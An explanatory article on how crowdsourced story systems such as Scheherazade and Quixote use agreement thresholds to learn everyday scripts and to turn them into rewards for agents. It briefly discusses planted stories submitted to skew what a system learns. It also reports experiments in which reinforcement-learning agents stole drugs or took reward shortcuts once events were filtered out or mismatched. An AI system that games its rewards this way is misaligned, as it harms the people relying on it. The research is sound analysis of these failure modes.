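# Agreement thresholds across many written accounts as a filter for rare content

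## What does it mean to filter stories by agreement?

Filtering stories by agreement is a method for learning, from many people's descriptions, how an everyday activity normally goes. Researchers ask a few dozen people to write down the steps of something ordinary, such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a doctor. A program groups the sentences that describe the same step, counts how many people mentioned each step, and discards those that too few people mentioned. The remaining steps form a model of the activity, which software can use to follow a story about the activity, tell a new one, or choose a simulated character's actions.

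Filtering by agreement assumes that people who know an activity tend to mention the same main steps, while their mistakes and digressions mostly differ. Counting how many accounts mention each step should therefore separate the main steps from the rest, and it often does. But a step can also be rare because few people need it or because only one community does it, and the filter then removes a correct step.

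An account, or story, is one person's written description of how an activity goes. An event is a group of sentences from different accounts that describe the same step. For example, "John enters the bank" and "John walks into the bank" belong to one event. The support of an event is the number or share of accounts in which it appears. The agreement threshold is the minimum support that an event, or an ordering of two events, needs to stay in the model.

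### One restaurant visit, five accounts

Suppose five people each describe a meal out.

1. Ana enters, sits down, orders, eats, pays, tips the table, leaves.
2. Ben enters, sits down, orders, hears a song he likes, eats, pays, leaves.
3. Chloe enters, sits down, orders, says a blessing, eats, pays.
4. Dev enters, reads the menu, tells the waiter about his nut allergy, orders, eats, pays, leaves.
5. Eli enters, reads the menu, orders, eats, slips out without paying.

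The rule is that an event must appear in at least two accounts.

| Event | Support | At a threshold of two |
|---|---|---|
| enters | 5 | stays |
| orders | 5 | stays |
| eats | 5 | stays |
| pays | 4 | stays |
| sits down | 3 | stays |
| leaves | 3 | stays |
| reads the menu | 2 | stays |
| tips the table | 1 | goes |
| hears a song | 1 | goes |
| says a blessing | 1 | goes |
| mentions the nut allergy | 1 | goes |
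| slips out without paying | 1 | goes |

The seven surviving events make up a sensible visit, though no single account contains all seven. Chloe didn't mention leaving, and Dev didn't mention sitting down. Merging the accounts therefore fills in omissions as well as removing oddities, which is a good part of the method's appeal.

The filter treats the sequence of events the same way. Three accounts put sitting down before ordering food, so that sequence passes. Two put reading the menu before ordering food, which is just enough. No account mentions both sitting down and reading the menu, so the model leaves those two events unordered, although diners usually sit down first.

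Raising the threshold quickly removes detail from the visit. A threshold of one keeps everything, including the tipped table. A threshold of three removes the menu, and a threshold of four leaves only entering, ordering, eating and paying.

### Where the idea comes from

These systems try to learn scripts, an idea older than the filter. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced scripts to account for what people know about everyday situations, and described a program that used them to understand text. Their 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, contains the restaurant script that most later work cites. It has a cast (customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner), props, and four scenes that run from entering to exiting. Scripts explain how people fill in what a story leaves out. If John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left,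 a reader assumes that he ate the lasagna.

Schank and Abelson assumed that people in a culture share such knowledge. Bower, Black and Turner tested this in *Scripts in Memory for Text* (1979) by asking Stanford undergraduates to list what people generally do in five routine situations. Thirty-three students described a meal at a fancy restaurant. After the researchers grouped paraphrases, the lists contained 730 mentions of actions, and only four of those mentions were of actions that just one student had named.

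Bower and colleagues built each script from the actions that more than a set percentage of students mentioned. They called the choice of percentage arbitrary, though a gap in the data near 25% gave them a natural place for the loosest threshold. At that threshold, the restaurant script has 25 actions. At the strictest, which fell between 55% and 75% depending on the situation, six remain: be seated, look at the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. These six omit leaving a tip, although an American diner who didn't tip would give offence. They also omit entering, although nobody can leave a restaurant without having entered. Support measures what people mention, which only loosely matches what they do.

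Writing scripts by hand is slow. One researcher needed 87 rules for a simple model of restaurant behaviour, and the designers of a game about a school prom needed more than 5,000. Ordinary text is a poor substitute because writers rarely spell out what everyone knows. For *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments* (2010), Regneri, Koller and Pinkal therefore used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to ask 25 people per activity for a typical sequence of events. They collected 493 accounts across 22 activities. Of the individual descriptions, 93% occurred only once word for word. A filter on exact wording would have discarded nearly everything, so support has to count groups of sentences that describe the same step. Their program lined up the accounts, merged descriptions of the same step, and deleted any step with only one description.

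Real accounts vary more than the toy ones. Regneri and colleagues print four descriptions of a fast-food meal in 23 rows, with one step to a row. Only two rows, ordering and receiving the food, have an entry from all four people. Thirteen have an entry from just one person, and ten of those come from the same very thorough writer, who recorded the cashier repeating the order and the credit card going back in its place. With these four accounts alone, a threshold of two would remove standing in line, clearing the tray and leaving the building. Standing in line is kept in the larger collection because other people described it too.

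A group at Georgia Tech then used scripts to capture social and cultural norms. In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) collected 30 stories about fast-food restaurants and 68 about taking a date to the cinema as a source of these norms. In their example, software that accompanies a person to the cinema should know to buy the popcorn before looking for the seats. This line of work produced Scheherazade, which learns the normal course of an activity from crowdsourced stories, and Quixote, which turns the result into rewards for an artificial agent. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison hypothesized that an AI able to read stories could learn the values "tacitly held by the culture" that produced them. Riedl argued in Georgia Tech's press statement of February 2016 that AI has to adopt "the values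 of a particular society". The broader idea still circulates. *a million authors of alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes training models on narratives that communities write.

The filter mattered more once scripts were used to represent acceptable behaviour rather than only to help programs read. A missing step had made a program slightly worse at reading, but now it meant that an agent would not learn to treat that step as normal.

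### Five kinds of rare content

Each of the five events that the toy filter removed is rare for a different reason.

- Slips of wording or order. Ana presumably tipped the waiter. Had she written that she paid before she sat down, that would have been a slip of order.
- Irrelevant detail. Ben did hear the song, but it has nothing to do with how restaurants work.
- Planted content. Suppose Eli wrote his account so that the system would learn to leave without paying. His is then a planted story, one that somebody submits in order to change what the system learns.
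- Minority practices. In Chloe's community everyone says a blessing before eating. In the whole collection she is the only one.
- Rare but correct actions. Most diners have no nut allergy. For those who do, telling the waiter may be the most important thing they do all evening.

The builders of these systems mostly had the first two in mind. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl describe the step as cleaning, because some stories contain errors, events unrelated to the activity, or events in the wrong order. They remove any sentence that does not join an event. Regneri and colleagues call the steps with a single description "spurious", and many surely were. But they also expected their approach to have trouble learning culture-specific and expert knowledge, and suggested asking particular groups of people. Li and colleagues also concede that their method has trouble capturing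 uncommon variations of a situation.

No threshold can sort the five kinds, because support is the rule's only input. The rule keeps an event *e* when its support *s(e)* is at least the threshold *k*. It therefore keeps or drops two events with equal support together, whatever they describe. In the toy case, the allergy and the unpaid bill both have a support of one, so any threshold that keeps the first also keeps the second. Lowering *k* readmits events in order of support, regardless of merit.

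A person reading the accounts could sometimes do better. In Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues' *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, "Sally slaps John" was one of the events in the cinema stories that fell short of the thresholds. It might be a joke, a digression by a writer who wanted a livelier plot, or an accurate report of a date that went badly, in which case the slap may even be a correct response to something John did. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. Eli's account has the same problem, since he may be confessing.

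Whether the order of two events is a mistake can depend on the setting. An account in which the customer pays before eating looks like a mistake among the five above, but customers normally pay first in the fast-food accounts that Regneri and colleagues collected.

### Why the accounts must be independent

Counting accounts works as evidence only if their errors are independent, so that knowing one person made a particular mistake does not change how likely it is that the next person made it. Errors are not independent if they come from a common source, copying or coordination.

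Suppose one storyteller in a hundred mistakenly writes "tips the table" instead of "tips the waiter". If two people write separately, both will make the slip in about one pair in 10,000, so a threshold of two is a strong filter. If the second person copies from the first, both accounts will contain the slip in about one pair in a hundred. The slip has a support of two in either case, so we can't tell from the count whether the second person copied.

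The independence requirement applies to errors. The correct parts of the accounts are not independent, since all five people mention ordering because they have all been to restaurants, and restaurants take orders. Correct steps gain support because they have a common cause in the activity itself. The filter relies on errors supposedly having no common cause, and an error that does have one gains support in the same way.

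Accounts can agree because of copying or coordination, as when Ben reads Ana's account before he writes his own, or Eli signs up again under another name. Common sources are harder to spot, and the researcher can be one. Bower and colleagues at first told their students to write "a completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor. Students responded with interesting stories about boring lectures, or with complaints about boring delays in the waiting room. They hadn't copied each other, but the word "boring" had pushed many of them towards the same sort of irrelevant content. The researchers rewrote the task to ask for a plain list of actions.

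Consistent data doesn't prove independence either. When Bower and colleagues split each group of students in half and compared how often the two halves mentioned each action, the correlations ranged from .80 to .88. So the counts are reliable, they wrote, "at least with a homogeneous group like Stanford undergraduates". But two halves of one psychology class share an age group, a campus and much of their experience of restaurants. A habit or blind spot common to the class would appear in both halves and raise the correlation.

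### Count thresholds and share thresholds

A threshold of "two of five accounts" could mean two accounts, however many people write, or 40% of all accounts. The first is a count threshold, which is a fixed number of accounts. The second is a share threshold, which is a fixed fraction of them. In a collection of a given size, either can be converted into the other, but as the collection grows, only the share threshold requires more accounts.

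| Accounts collected | A count threshold of 4, as a share | A share threshold of 1 in 15, as a number of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27% | 1 |
| 30 | 13% | 2 |
| 60 | 6.7% | 4 |
| 100 | 4% | 7 |
| 600 | 0.7% | 40 |

With 15 accounts, the share threshold removes nothing because a single mention is enough to meet it. With 60, the share and count thresholds are the same. Above 60, the count threshold is more permissive, and the difference grows with the number of accounts.

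Suppose a minority practice appears in one account out of 50. A hundred accounts will contain it about twice, which is too few for either rule. Six hundred will contain it about 12 times, which passes a count threshold of 4 but falls far short of the 40 that the share threshold requires. Under a count threshold, collecting more accounts eventually admits the practice, along with any slip that one person in 50 makes. The share threshold excludes both however many people write, except when chance raises their share in a small sample.

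Bower and colleagues required agreement from a quarter of the students, which was nine people for the restaurant and six for the doctor's visit, since fewer students described the latter. Regneri and colleagues used a fixed count of two. They discarded 15% of their accounts as unusable, which left about 19 per activity, so two was roughly one in ten. Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues, in *A Crowdsourced Database of Event Sequence Descriptions* (2016), later gathered 100 accounts for each of 40 activities. With that many accounts, a threshold of two would require agreement from only one person in fifty.

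## How does a system find the events that many stories share?

Scheherazade, the Georgia Tech system, applies several thresholds as it builds a model from raw stories. It keeps an event only if enough sentences describe it, and an ordering of two events only if enough stories support it. It can later drop an event that had enough sentences because too little is known about where the event belongs.

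Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, wanted a game player to be able to name any topic, such as a bank robbery, and soon afterwards play through a story about it. To do this, the system needs a map of what can happen in a robbery and in what order, which they call a plot graph. It contains events, orderings (John enters the bank before he leaves it), mutual exclusions (Sally either puts the money in a bag or hands it over directly) and optional events, which a story can skip.

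### Sentences that a program can compare

The system collects stories from Mechanical Turk workers, who earn roughly 60 cents for each description of a typical case of the topic. For the robbery, writers had to use a robber called John and a bank teller called Sally. Each sentence should contain one event and one verb, and pronouns, conditionals and compound sentences are not allowed. For example, writers should use "John points his gun at Sally. Sally screams." instead of "When he pointed his gun at her, she screamed", because a program would have to split the second version and work out who "she" is.

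These rules make the later steps much easier, but they also limit what people can report. A rare but correct action usually depends on a condition. For example, a diner tells the waiter about a nut allergy if he has one. Because the rules forbid conditionals, a writer can include this only by giving the diner in the story an allergy, and most people asked to describe a typical visit presumably won't. Some rare content is therefore missing before any threshold applies.

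### From sentences to events

The program next compares sentences to decide which ones describe the same step. In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, by Li and colleagues, a parser first breaks each sentence into grammatical relations. In "John orders food", for example, John is the subject of "orders" and food is its object. To compare this with "Mary buys a burger", the program pairs subject with subject and object with object. It then scores how close the paired words are in WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and adds up the scores for the best pairing.

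The comparison also uses each sentence's position in its story. People at a cinema wait in line for tickets and may wait in line again for popcorn, and the wording alone may not separate the two. Adding position raised the purity of the groups in the cinema stories from 64.2% to 72.4%. Purity is the share of sentences that belong with the majority of their group. A group with four sentences about entering the bank and one about approaching the counter has a purity of 80%.

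A clustering algorithm called OPTICS then finds groups of sentences that lie close together. Each group becomes an event, and sentences with too few close neighbours belong to no event. The algorithm's minimum group size is the agreement threshold for events.

However, the minimum applies to sentences, and one storyteller may contribute more than one sentence to the same group, for example by writing "Sally is scared" and then "Sally is terrified." A group of four sentences could therefore come from only three people, so group size is a close but inexact measure of support.

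### Which orderings count

Suppose *n* stories contain both event A and event B, and *k* of them put A first. Li and colleagues ask how surprising that would be if the order were a coin toss. Their confidence that A comes before B is the chance that *n* fair tosses would produce fewer than *k* heads:

confidence = [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k* − 1)] / 2^*n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* stories out of *n*. The system accepts the ordering if the confidence exceeds a threshold called Tp, which must be above 0.5.

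(The sum in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* runs from 1 to *k*, which looks like a slip. If ten stories split evenly, that version gives both orders a confidence of 0.62, although Li and colleagues say that a Tp above 0.5 makes it impossible to accept both. Summing from 0 to *k* − 1 restores the guarantee, and the figures below use it.)

| Stories with both events | Stories with A first | Share | Confidence |
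|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.90 |

So at a Tp of 0.7, the share of stories that must agree depends on how many there are, rather than being fixed at 70%. Thirty out of 50 are enough, but six out of ten are not. If there are only two stories, they pass if they agree, which is rather lenient, but a single story never passes.

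This test works as a second filter on rare events, since a group can reach the minimum size and still not make it into the plot graph. If an event appears in four of 60 stories and occurs independently of another that appears in 20, the two will share only one or two stories, and one story can't establish an order. Li and colleagues note that rare events drop out of the graphs automatically because none of their orderings passes the test.

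No single value of Tp suits every part of a graph, so the system starts with a high value, about 0.7, and relaxes it locally. It compares the distance between two events in the graph with their average distance in the stories. Suppose the graph puts buying tickets before entering the cinema, but has no ordering for finding seats. If people typically find their seats two steps after buying tickets, a link from entering to finding seats would make the graph match that distance. The system can add this link even though its confidence is below Tp. It skips links that would create a loop or increase the mean squared difference between graph distances and story distances across the graph.

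Relaxing Tp reduced this error by an average of 21.0% for the fast-food stories and 7.5% for the cinema stories across 32 combinations of settings. It restores only orderings, so it does not recover sentences that the grouping step left outside every event.

Li and colleagues checked the orderings by asking 144 people about pairs of events from the cinema graph. Where the graph put one event directly before another, 70% of the answers agreed. Where it left two events unordered, only 28% agreed, since most people thought one order was more likely. Some of those pairs may still be correctly unordered, because an order can be more likely without being required. Even so, the graph seems to omit correct orderings more often than it includes false ones, as one would expect from a high threshold.

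### Alternatives, and steps a story can skip

In some accounts of a robbery, the robber hands over a note, and in others he pulls out a gun. A system that merged the accounts without detecting these alternatives would have the robber do both. Scheherazade detects them with mutual information, a measure of how much the presence of one event reveals about the presence of another.

Let E1 be 1 for a story that contains the first event and 0 for one that does not, and define E2 likewise for the second event. Then

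MI(E1, E2) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of a and b, where each is 1 if a story contains the corresponding event and 0 if it doesn't. Here p(a, b) is the share of stories with a given combination, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares with each value considered separately. If the two events are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero.

The system records two events as mutually exclusive if their mutual information exceeds a threshold, Tm, and the two terms for stories with exactly one of the events add up to a positive number. The second condition is needed because two events that always occur together also have high mutual information.

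Suppose 20 of 60 stories include a note, John pulls out a gun in another 20, and no story has both events. With natural logarithms, the terms for a note alone and a gun alone are 0.135 each, the term for neither is −0.096, and the term for both is zero. The total is about 0.17, well above the 0.05 threshold that the researchers used for the robbery.

Suppose the note appears in only four stories, and still never with the gun. The total falls to about 0.03, below the threshold. The system would then not treat the note as an alternative to the gun, and it could generate a story that contains both. Rare events that pass the group-size threshold can therefore still be combined with events they should replace.

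Scheherazade makes some events optional to avoid a contradiction. It normally treats everything that comes before an event as a requirement for it. But it sometimes infers from the data both that A comes before B and that A excludes B. B could then never happen, because it would have to wait for A, and A would rule it out. In that case the system makes both events optional, unless another event leading to B excludes A and so provides a different route. In the bank robbery, "Sally greets John" is optional, so John can pull out his gun without waiting for her to say hello.

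The word "optional" is therefore a little misleading, because it marks events involved in a contradiction and does not directly depend on how many people mentioned them. An event from six stories in 60 can become a requirement for the events that follow it. If enough diners mentioned their nut allergies for the event to be kept, the plot graph might well require every diner to have a nut allergy.

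### The bank robbery

For the robbery, Li and colleagues collected 60 stories. They set the minimum group size to 4, Tp to 0.6 and Tm to 0.05, and obtained a plot graph with 31 events. If each sentence in a group has a different author, the minimum of four sentences represents one story in 15. They describe Tp here as a threshold on "statistical frequency", so the 0.6 may be a share of stories instead of the confidence defined above.

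People did a good deal of the work.

| Step | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting stories | posts the request online | reject stories that break the language rules |
| Grouping sentences | forms groups with 80.4% purity | correct the groups |
| Selecting events | drops groups with fewer than four sentences | choose the minimum |
| Ordering events and finding alternatives | calculates both from the stories | choose Tp and Tm |
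| Labelling events | | write a name for each one |

The corrections to the groups matter most for judging the method. At 80.4% purity, about one sentence in five was in the wrong group. The researchers planned to have crowd workers fix such errors, but they hadn't built that step, so they fixed the groups themselves. The published plot graph therefore shows the result of applying the thresholds to carefully corrected groups, and a fully automatic run would probably have produced a worse graph.

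In the game, John enters the bank, sees Sally, waits in line and approaches her. The player can then hand over a note or a bag, or pull out a gun, while Sally may greet him or become scared. If the player chooses the gun, the program removes the note and several events that depended on it. It also removes the greeting, because a teller facing a gun is unlikely to say hello. The 60 original stories yield at least 149,148 possible sequences.

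Some of these sequences are odd. In one of the two generated stories that Li and colleagues print, John gives Sally the bag before he shows her the gun. They think an ordering may be missing there, and suspect more generally that some orderings are missing because too few stories contain the events. The graph is also too strict in places. For example, it makes "John demands money" and "Sally gives John bag" mutually exclusive, although a robber can demand money and receive it in a bag.

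A later version of the graph, in *Scheherazade* (Li and Riedl, 2015), has 34 events. It adds "John drives to bank", "John scans bank" and "Sally cries".

### What human judges changed

The number of possible stories doesn't measure whether they make sense, so Li, Lee-Urban, Johnston and Riedl (2013), in *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, asked 360 people to repair bank-robbery stories. Sixty people each edited one of the original human stories. The other 300 edited 100 generated stories, three people per story. Each person could delete sentences, move them or add up to three new ones. Every story contained one obviously wrong sentence, and the researchers accepted a person's edits only if they removed it.

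| Average per story | Human stories | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original number of events | 12.78 | 23.14 |
| Events added by judges | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Events deleted by judges | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Deletions without "wait in line" and "open door" | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Judges added about as much to the generated stories as to the human ones, so the filter had removed little that they felt was missing. They deleted more than twice as much from the generated stories as from the human ones, but two events explain nearly all of the difference. "Wait in line" and "open door" accounted for 64.5% of the deletions from generated stories. Six of the 60 original stories mentioned waiting in line and nine mentioned opening the door, so both events passed a minimum of four stories but would have been removed by a minimum of ten.

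The deletions could mean that the threshold was too low and let in things that bank robbers don't normally do. This seems most plausible for waiting in line. A robber who plans to pass the teller a note has reason to queue, but one who bursts in with a gun does not, so a judge reading the second kind of story might well remove the queue.

The judges may instead have cut events that were correct but not worth mentioning. "John enters bank" already implies that John opens the door, so a judge could delete the door event simply to make the story read better. Generated stories were nearly twice as long as human ones because the graph merges details that different people included. Mechanical Turk workers also want the employer to accept their work, which gives them some reason to find something to change.

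The experiment can't settle the matter, because we can't tell from a deletion why it was made. The second reading seems stronger for the door, and either reading could fit the queue. It would have helped to ask judges separately whether an event could happen in this robbery and whether the story needed to mention it.

The plot graph may also be at fault. Only one person in ten mentioned waiting in line, but John waits in line in both of the generated stories printed in 2012. Once an event passes the threshold, the graph no longer records how rare it was. If the system had included the wait in only one of every ten generated stories, there might have been far fewer deletions, even with the same threshold.

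The judges also left the two events in some stories. Together, the events account for about 0.49 deletions per generated story. That means judges cut about a quarter of their appearances if both events appeared in every story, and a larger share if they appeared less often.

Judges often moved "Sally cries" instead of deleting it. Few of the original stories included this event, and even fewer included it along with any particular other event, so the system had little evidence about when Sally cries.

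The main weakness of the generated stories was the order of events. Judges moved several events in the average generated story and fewer than one in the average human story. About a third of these moves produced an order the plot graph already allowed, so not every move corrected a mistake in the graph. The 2013 abstract describes the generated stories as comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people, which is a fair description of their content but less fair of their ordering.

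### When grouping changes the count

All of these thresholds depend on how accurately the program groups descriptions. If it fails to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same step, it counts them separately, and a well-supported event can look like several poorly supported ones.

Suppose six stories in a collection about restaurants each include a diner with a nut allergy. In three, the diner tells the waiter about the allergy. In two, the diner asks whether the sauce contains peanuts, and in one, the diner has the waiter check with the kitchen. A person would probably put all six sentences in one group. A program that relies on grammar and related words may form three groups, and if each group needs at least four sentences, it would discard them all, even though six stories include the precaution.

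A common event can survive the same error. If 50 people mention ordering food and the program splits their sentences into two groups, at least one group has 25 or more. The worst result is a duplicate event, which Li and colleagues found in their graphs. But a split can remove a rare event entirely. If each of six mentions is equally likely to land in either of two groups, they divide three and three about 31% of the time, and neither group reaches the threshold of four. An event with four mentions survives only if they all land in the same group, which happens one time in eight.

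Purity doesn't detect this problem. A program that put every sentence in its own group would achieve 100% purity, since no group would contain a sentence that didn't belong. Recall is more informative because it measures roughly what share of the connections between matching sentences the program finds. In tests by Li and colleagues, recall was 68.8% for the fast-food stories and 58.7% for the cinema stories. They had set the program to form groups cautiously, which kept the groups clean but left many sentences out. The effect was stronger for the cinema stories, where people used more varied language. Those stories also contained rare social events such as hugging.

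Merging different actions inflates the count instead. If two writers have John drop the note and two have him drop the bag, a program that matches on "John drops" may put all four sentences in one group. That group passes the threshold of four, although only two stories support each action. Even one stray sentence can lift a group of three over the threshold.

The program can also lose a rare event by grouping it with a common one. "Dev tells the waiter his order" and "Dev tells the waiter his allergy" have the same subject, verb and listener. If the program groups them together, the allergy adds one to the count for ordering food, and a person who labels the group will call it "orders". Lowering the minimum group size would not recover the allergy, because the program kept the sentence but counted it as an order.

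Li and colleagues proposed a second round of crowdsourcing to repair the groups. Workers would mark sentences that did not belong in their group and find better places for them. A sentence would leave its group only if enough workers agreed, so the repair would also depend on an agreement threshold.

### Grouping with language models

Language models can now decide whether two passages of ordinary prose describe the same thing, which removes much of the need for simple sentences. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini to compare the plots of whole stories and measure how much generated stories differ, whereas Scheherazade looks for what stories have in common. Both tasks require recognising the same event in different words.

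Their prompt tells the model to represent each story as a graph of events, characters, places and objects. Links show who does what to whom and which event comes next. The model replaces names with labels such as Character1 and Location1, so that two stories with the same plot but different heroes get the same graph. It then estimates how many parts of one graph somebody would have to add, remove or relabel to obtain the other:

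normalised distance = number of changes / size of the larger graph

A distance of 0 means that two stories have the same structure. For stories by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model trained to follow instructions, the average distance was 0.366. After Sahu and colleagues trained it to write more varied stories, the average rose to 0.545. They report that the measure matches judgments of structural variety better than measures based on text similarity do. They also tried extracting the graphs first and calculating the distances with a conventional program. This gave comparable results but took far more resources, so they used the model to estimate the distances directly.

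A language model is attractive for an agreement filter mainly because it should split fewer rare events into separate groups. It has a good chance of matching a question about peanuts with a remark about an allergy, which serve the same purpose but share hardly any words. This should help most with actions that few people mention and everybody phrases differently.

The model may still merge different events, particularly when its labels are abstract. If it labels both the order and the allergy "Character1 informs Character2", it loses the important difference between them. And because one model reads all the stories, if it misinterprets an unfamiliar practice, it is likely to repeat the error in every account that mentions that practice.

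The distances also can't replace support, because a distance of 0.4 between two stories doesn't show which events they share or how many other people mentioned those events. To turn this method into a filter, a designer would have to make the model list the sentences behind each event, count the people who wrote them, and choose a minimum count.

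## What does an agent learn from the filtered stories?

Quixote, the second Georgia Tech system, turns a plot graph into rewards for an agent, which is a simulated character or robot that chooses its own actions. The agent learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulated world many thousands of times, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settles on the behaviour with the highest total. The rewards largely determine what the agent learns, and Quixote sets them from the stories.

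A story generator leaves out events that fall below the threshold, but in Quixote the agent loses a point for performing one.

### From stories to rewards

Quixote starts from the cleaned events, so sentences that didn't join any event are already gone. It takes the sequences that the plot graph allows and merges those that begin the same way into a tree. Each path through the tree is one permitted version of the activity. For the restaurant, the tree might begin with "enters" and then split into "sits down" and "reads the menu".

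As the agent acts, Quixote tracks its position in the tree. The agent earns a reward only for an event that comes next on a branch, and then moves along that branch. Harrison and colleagues added the tree because stories contain many actions that an agent can repeat. If entering a building always earned a reward, the agent could keep collecting rewards by walking in and out.

The size of the reward depends on support. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, define an event's importance as the share of stories that contain it. They reason that storytellers will include an event more often if it matters more to the outcome. In their experiment:

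reward for the next event = 10 × (stories that contain the event / all stories)

reward for anything else = −1

They chose the 10 because it worked in practice, and they expect other environments to need other values.

In the example of the five restaurant accounts, with a threshold of two, suppose the agent orders food for Dev, who has a nut allergy. All five accounts mention ordering, so ordering earns 10 points. Two mention reading the menu, which earns 4. Only Dev's account mentions the allergy, so the filter removed that event, and telling the waiter about it earns −1.

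| Treatment of the allergy event | Reads menu | Tells waiter | Orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of one, so the event stays | 4 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Event missing and worth nothing | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Event missing under Quixote's rule | 4 | −1 | 10 | 13 |

An agent gets 14 in every case if it keeps quiet about the allergy. It would therefore learn to tell the waiter in the first case and to keep quiet in the third. In the second, it would have no reason to prefer either choice.

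Leaving without paying also earns −1, as does each step across the dining room, so the rule penalizes theft and walking as much as a sensible precaution.

The agent will still take unrewarded actions when it needs them to reach the next event. For example, it crosses the room because it can't order from the doorway. Reinforcement learning therefore fills in steps that storytellers left out. Harrison and Riedl wanted this, since nobody writing a story describes every movement a robot has to make. But the agent learns only the omitted steps that the simulated world requires. It never learns to mention an allergy, because the waiter will take its order either way.

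Weighting by support can also teach the agent to skip events that passed the filter. Suppose an optional event appears in one story in 15, the minimum for the bank robbery, and so earns 0.67 points. If reaching it takes one extra action, the agent loses a third of a point overall and learns to skip it. If reaching it takes no extra action, the agent gains points and includes the event every time. An optional event is worth including when its share of the stories exceeds the number of extra actions divided by 10.

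So the weights don't make the agent do rare things rarely. They also don't make it choose between alternatives in proportion to how often each appears in the stories. If 55% of the stories have a gun and 45% have a note, and both take equal effort and lead to equal rewards afterwards, the agent always uses the gun.

### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl tested these rewards in Pharmacy World, a grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home strong or weak drugs, preferably strong. Buying strong drugs requires money and a prescription, and each medical examination has a 25% chance of ending without a prescription. Weak drugs require only money. The agent can also steal things, which takes fewer steps than asking for them.

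For Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl drew a plot graph by hand and generated 213 stories from it, rather than collecting stories from a crowd. The stories formed a tree with 827 nodes. Pharmacy World therefore tests whether the rewards work when the stories are already correct, but it does not test the agreement filter. The support figures presumably also come from the 213 generated stories, so they reflect how often an event occurs in the graph's possible stories rather than how many people thought of it.

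The agent practised for 200,000 runs. It then behaved acceptably in all three situations that could arise.

- If the first examination succeeds, the agent gets its prescription at the clinic, withdraws money from the bank, buys the strong drugs and goes home.
- If the first fails, it withdraws the money, tries the doctor's office, gets a prescription there and buys the strong drugs.
- If both fail, it buys the weak drugs.

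Harrison and colleagues then showed 83 people pairs of replays and asked which agent seemed more humanlike. One rival agent had earned a reward only for bringing home drugs. The researchers had scripted the other rival to copy what a majority of three human players did, an agreement threshold of two in three.

| Examinations | Rival | Chose Quixote | Chose rival | Equally humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
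| First succeeds | drugs-only agent | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| First fails | drugs-only agent | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Both fail | drugs-only agent | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| First succeeds | human-based agent | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| First fails | human-based agent | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Both fail | human-based agent | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Quixote clearly beat the drugs-only agent, with 74 of 108 answers in its favour. It lost to the human-based agent whenever an examination failed. Individual answers are noisy, though. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote and the human-based agent behaved identically, but people still judged one of them more humanlike in 12 of the 33 answers.

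Harrison and colleagues attribute the losses to the order of errands. After a failed examination, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before they did anything else. The Quixote agent went to the bank in between, because the stories allowed either order and this one was more efficient. The same could happen with a plot graph that lacks a correct ordering, and crowdsourced graphs seem to lack quite a few.

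### What happens when an event is missing

The most useful experiment for judging the filter was designed to test what happens when a story event matches none of the agent's actions. Harrison and colleagues removed single events from the tree and retrained the agent. Most removals did no harm, but the agent stole when the removed event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs.

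The rewards explain why. Buying takes two actions, a request and a purchase, while stealing takes one. Suppose every story includes the purchase, so that it earns the full 10 points:

| How the program matches the purchase | Request and buy | Take without asking |
|---|---|---|
| To buying only | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 |
| To nothing, because the event is missing | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 |
| To both buying and picking up | −1 + 10 = 9 | 10 |

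The third row also comes from their experiments. A word-comparison program matched "Buy Strong Drugs" to the action of picking the drugs up, and the agent learned to take them without paying. One remedy is to weight the reward by the program's confidence score for each match. With scores of 0.9 for buying and 0.7 for picking up, the totals would be 8 and 7, and the agent would pay.

An agreement threshold could cause an event to be missing, as in the second row, and buying weak drugs is a plausible candidate. Harrison and Riedl included the weak drugs because two failed examinations would otherwise leave the agent no way to finish except theft. If the two examinations fail independently, both fail in 6.25% of visits, or one in 16. If 60 real customers wrote the stories and mentioned this outcome as often as it happens, a threshold of four accounts would keep the purchase of weak drugs only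 about half the time. People describing a typical visit would probably mention it less often than it happens.

The filter could therefore remove a lawful fallback that few people need, and the agent would then steal.

### Robbery World

For Robbery World, Harrison and colleagues used filtered accounts from a crowd. They took the 60 bank-robbery stories from the earlier Scheherazade work, cleaned them, and obtained about 350,000 permitted sequences, most of which differ only in the order of events. The program learns to choose actions for John, Sally and the police, who share 97 possible actions.

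Without the stories, the program found shortcuts. When any ending earned the reward, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward depended on John leaving with the money, he entered, opened the cash register himself, took the cash and left. He never dealt with Sally, although every sequence from the stories has him dealing with her or the police.

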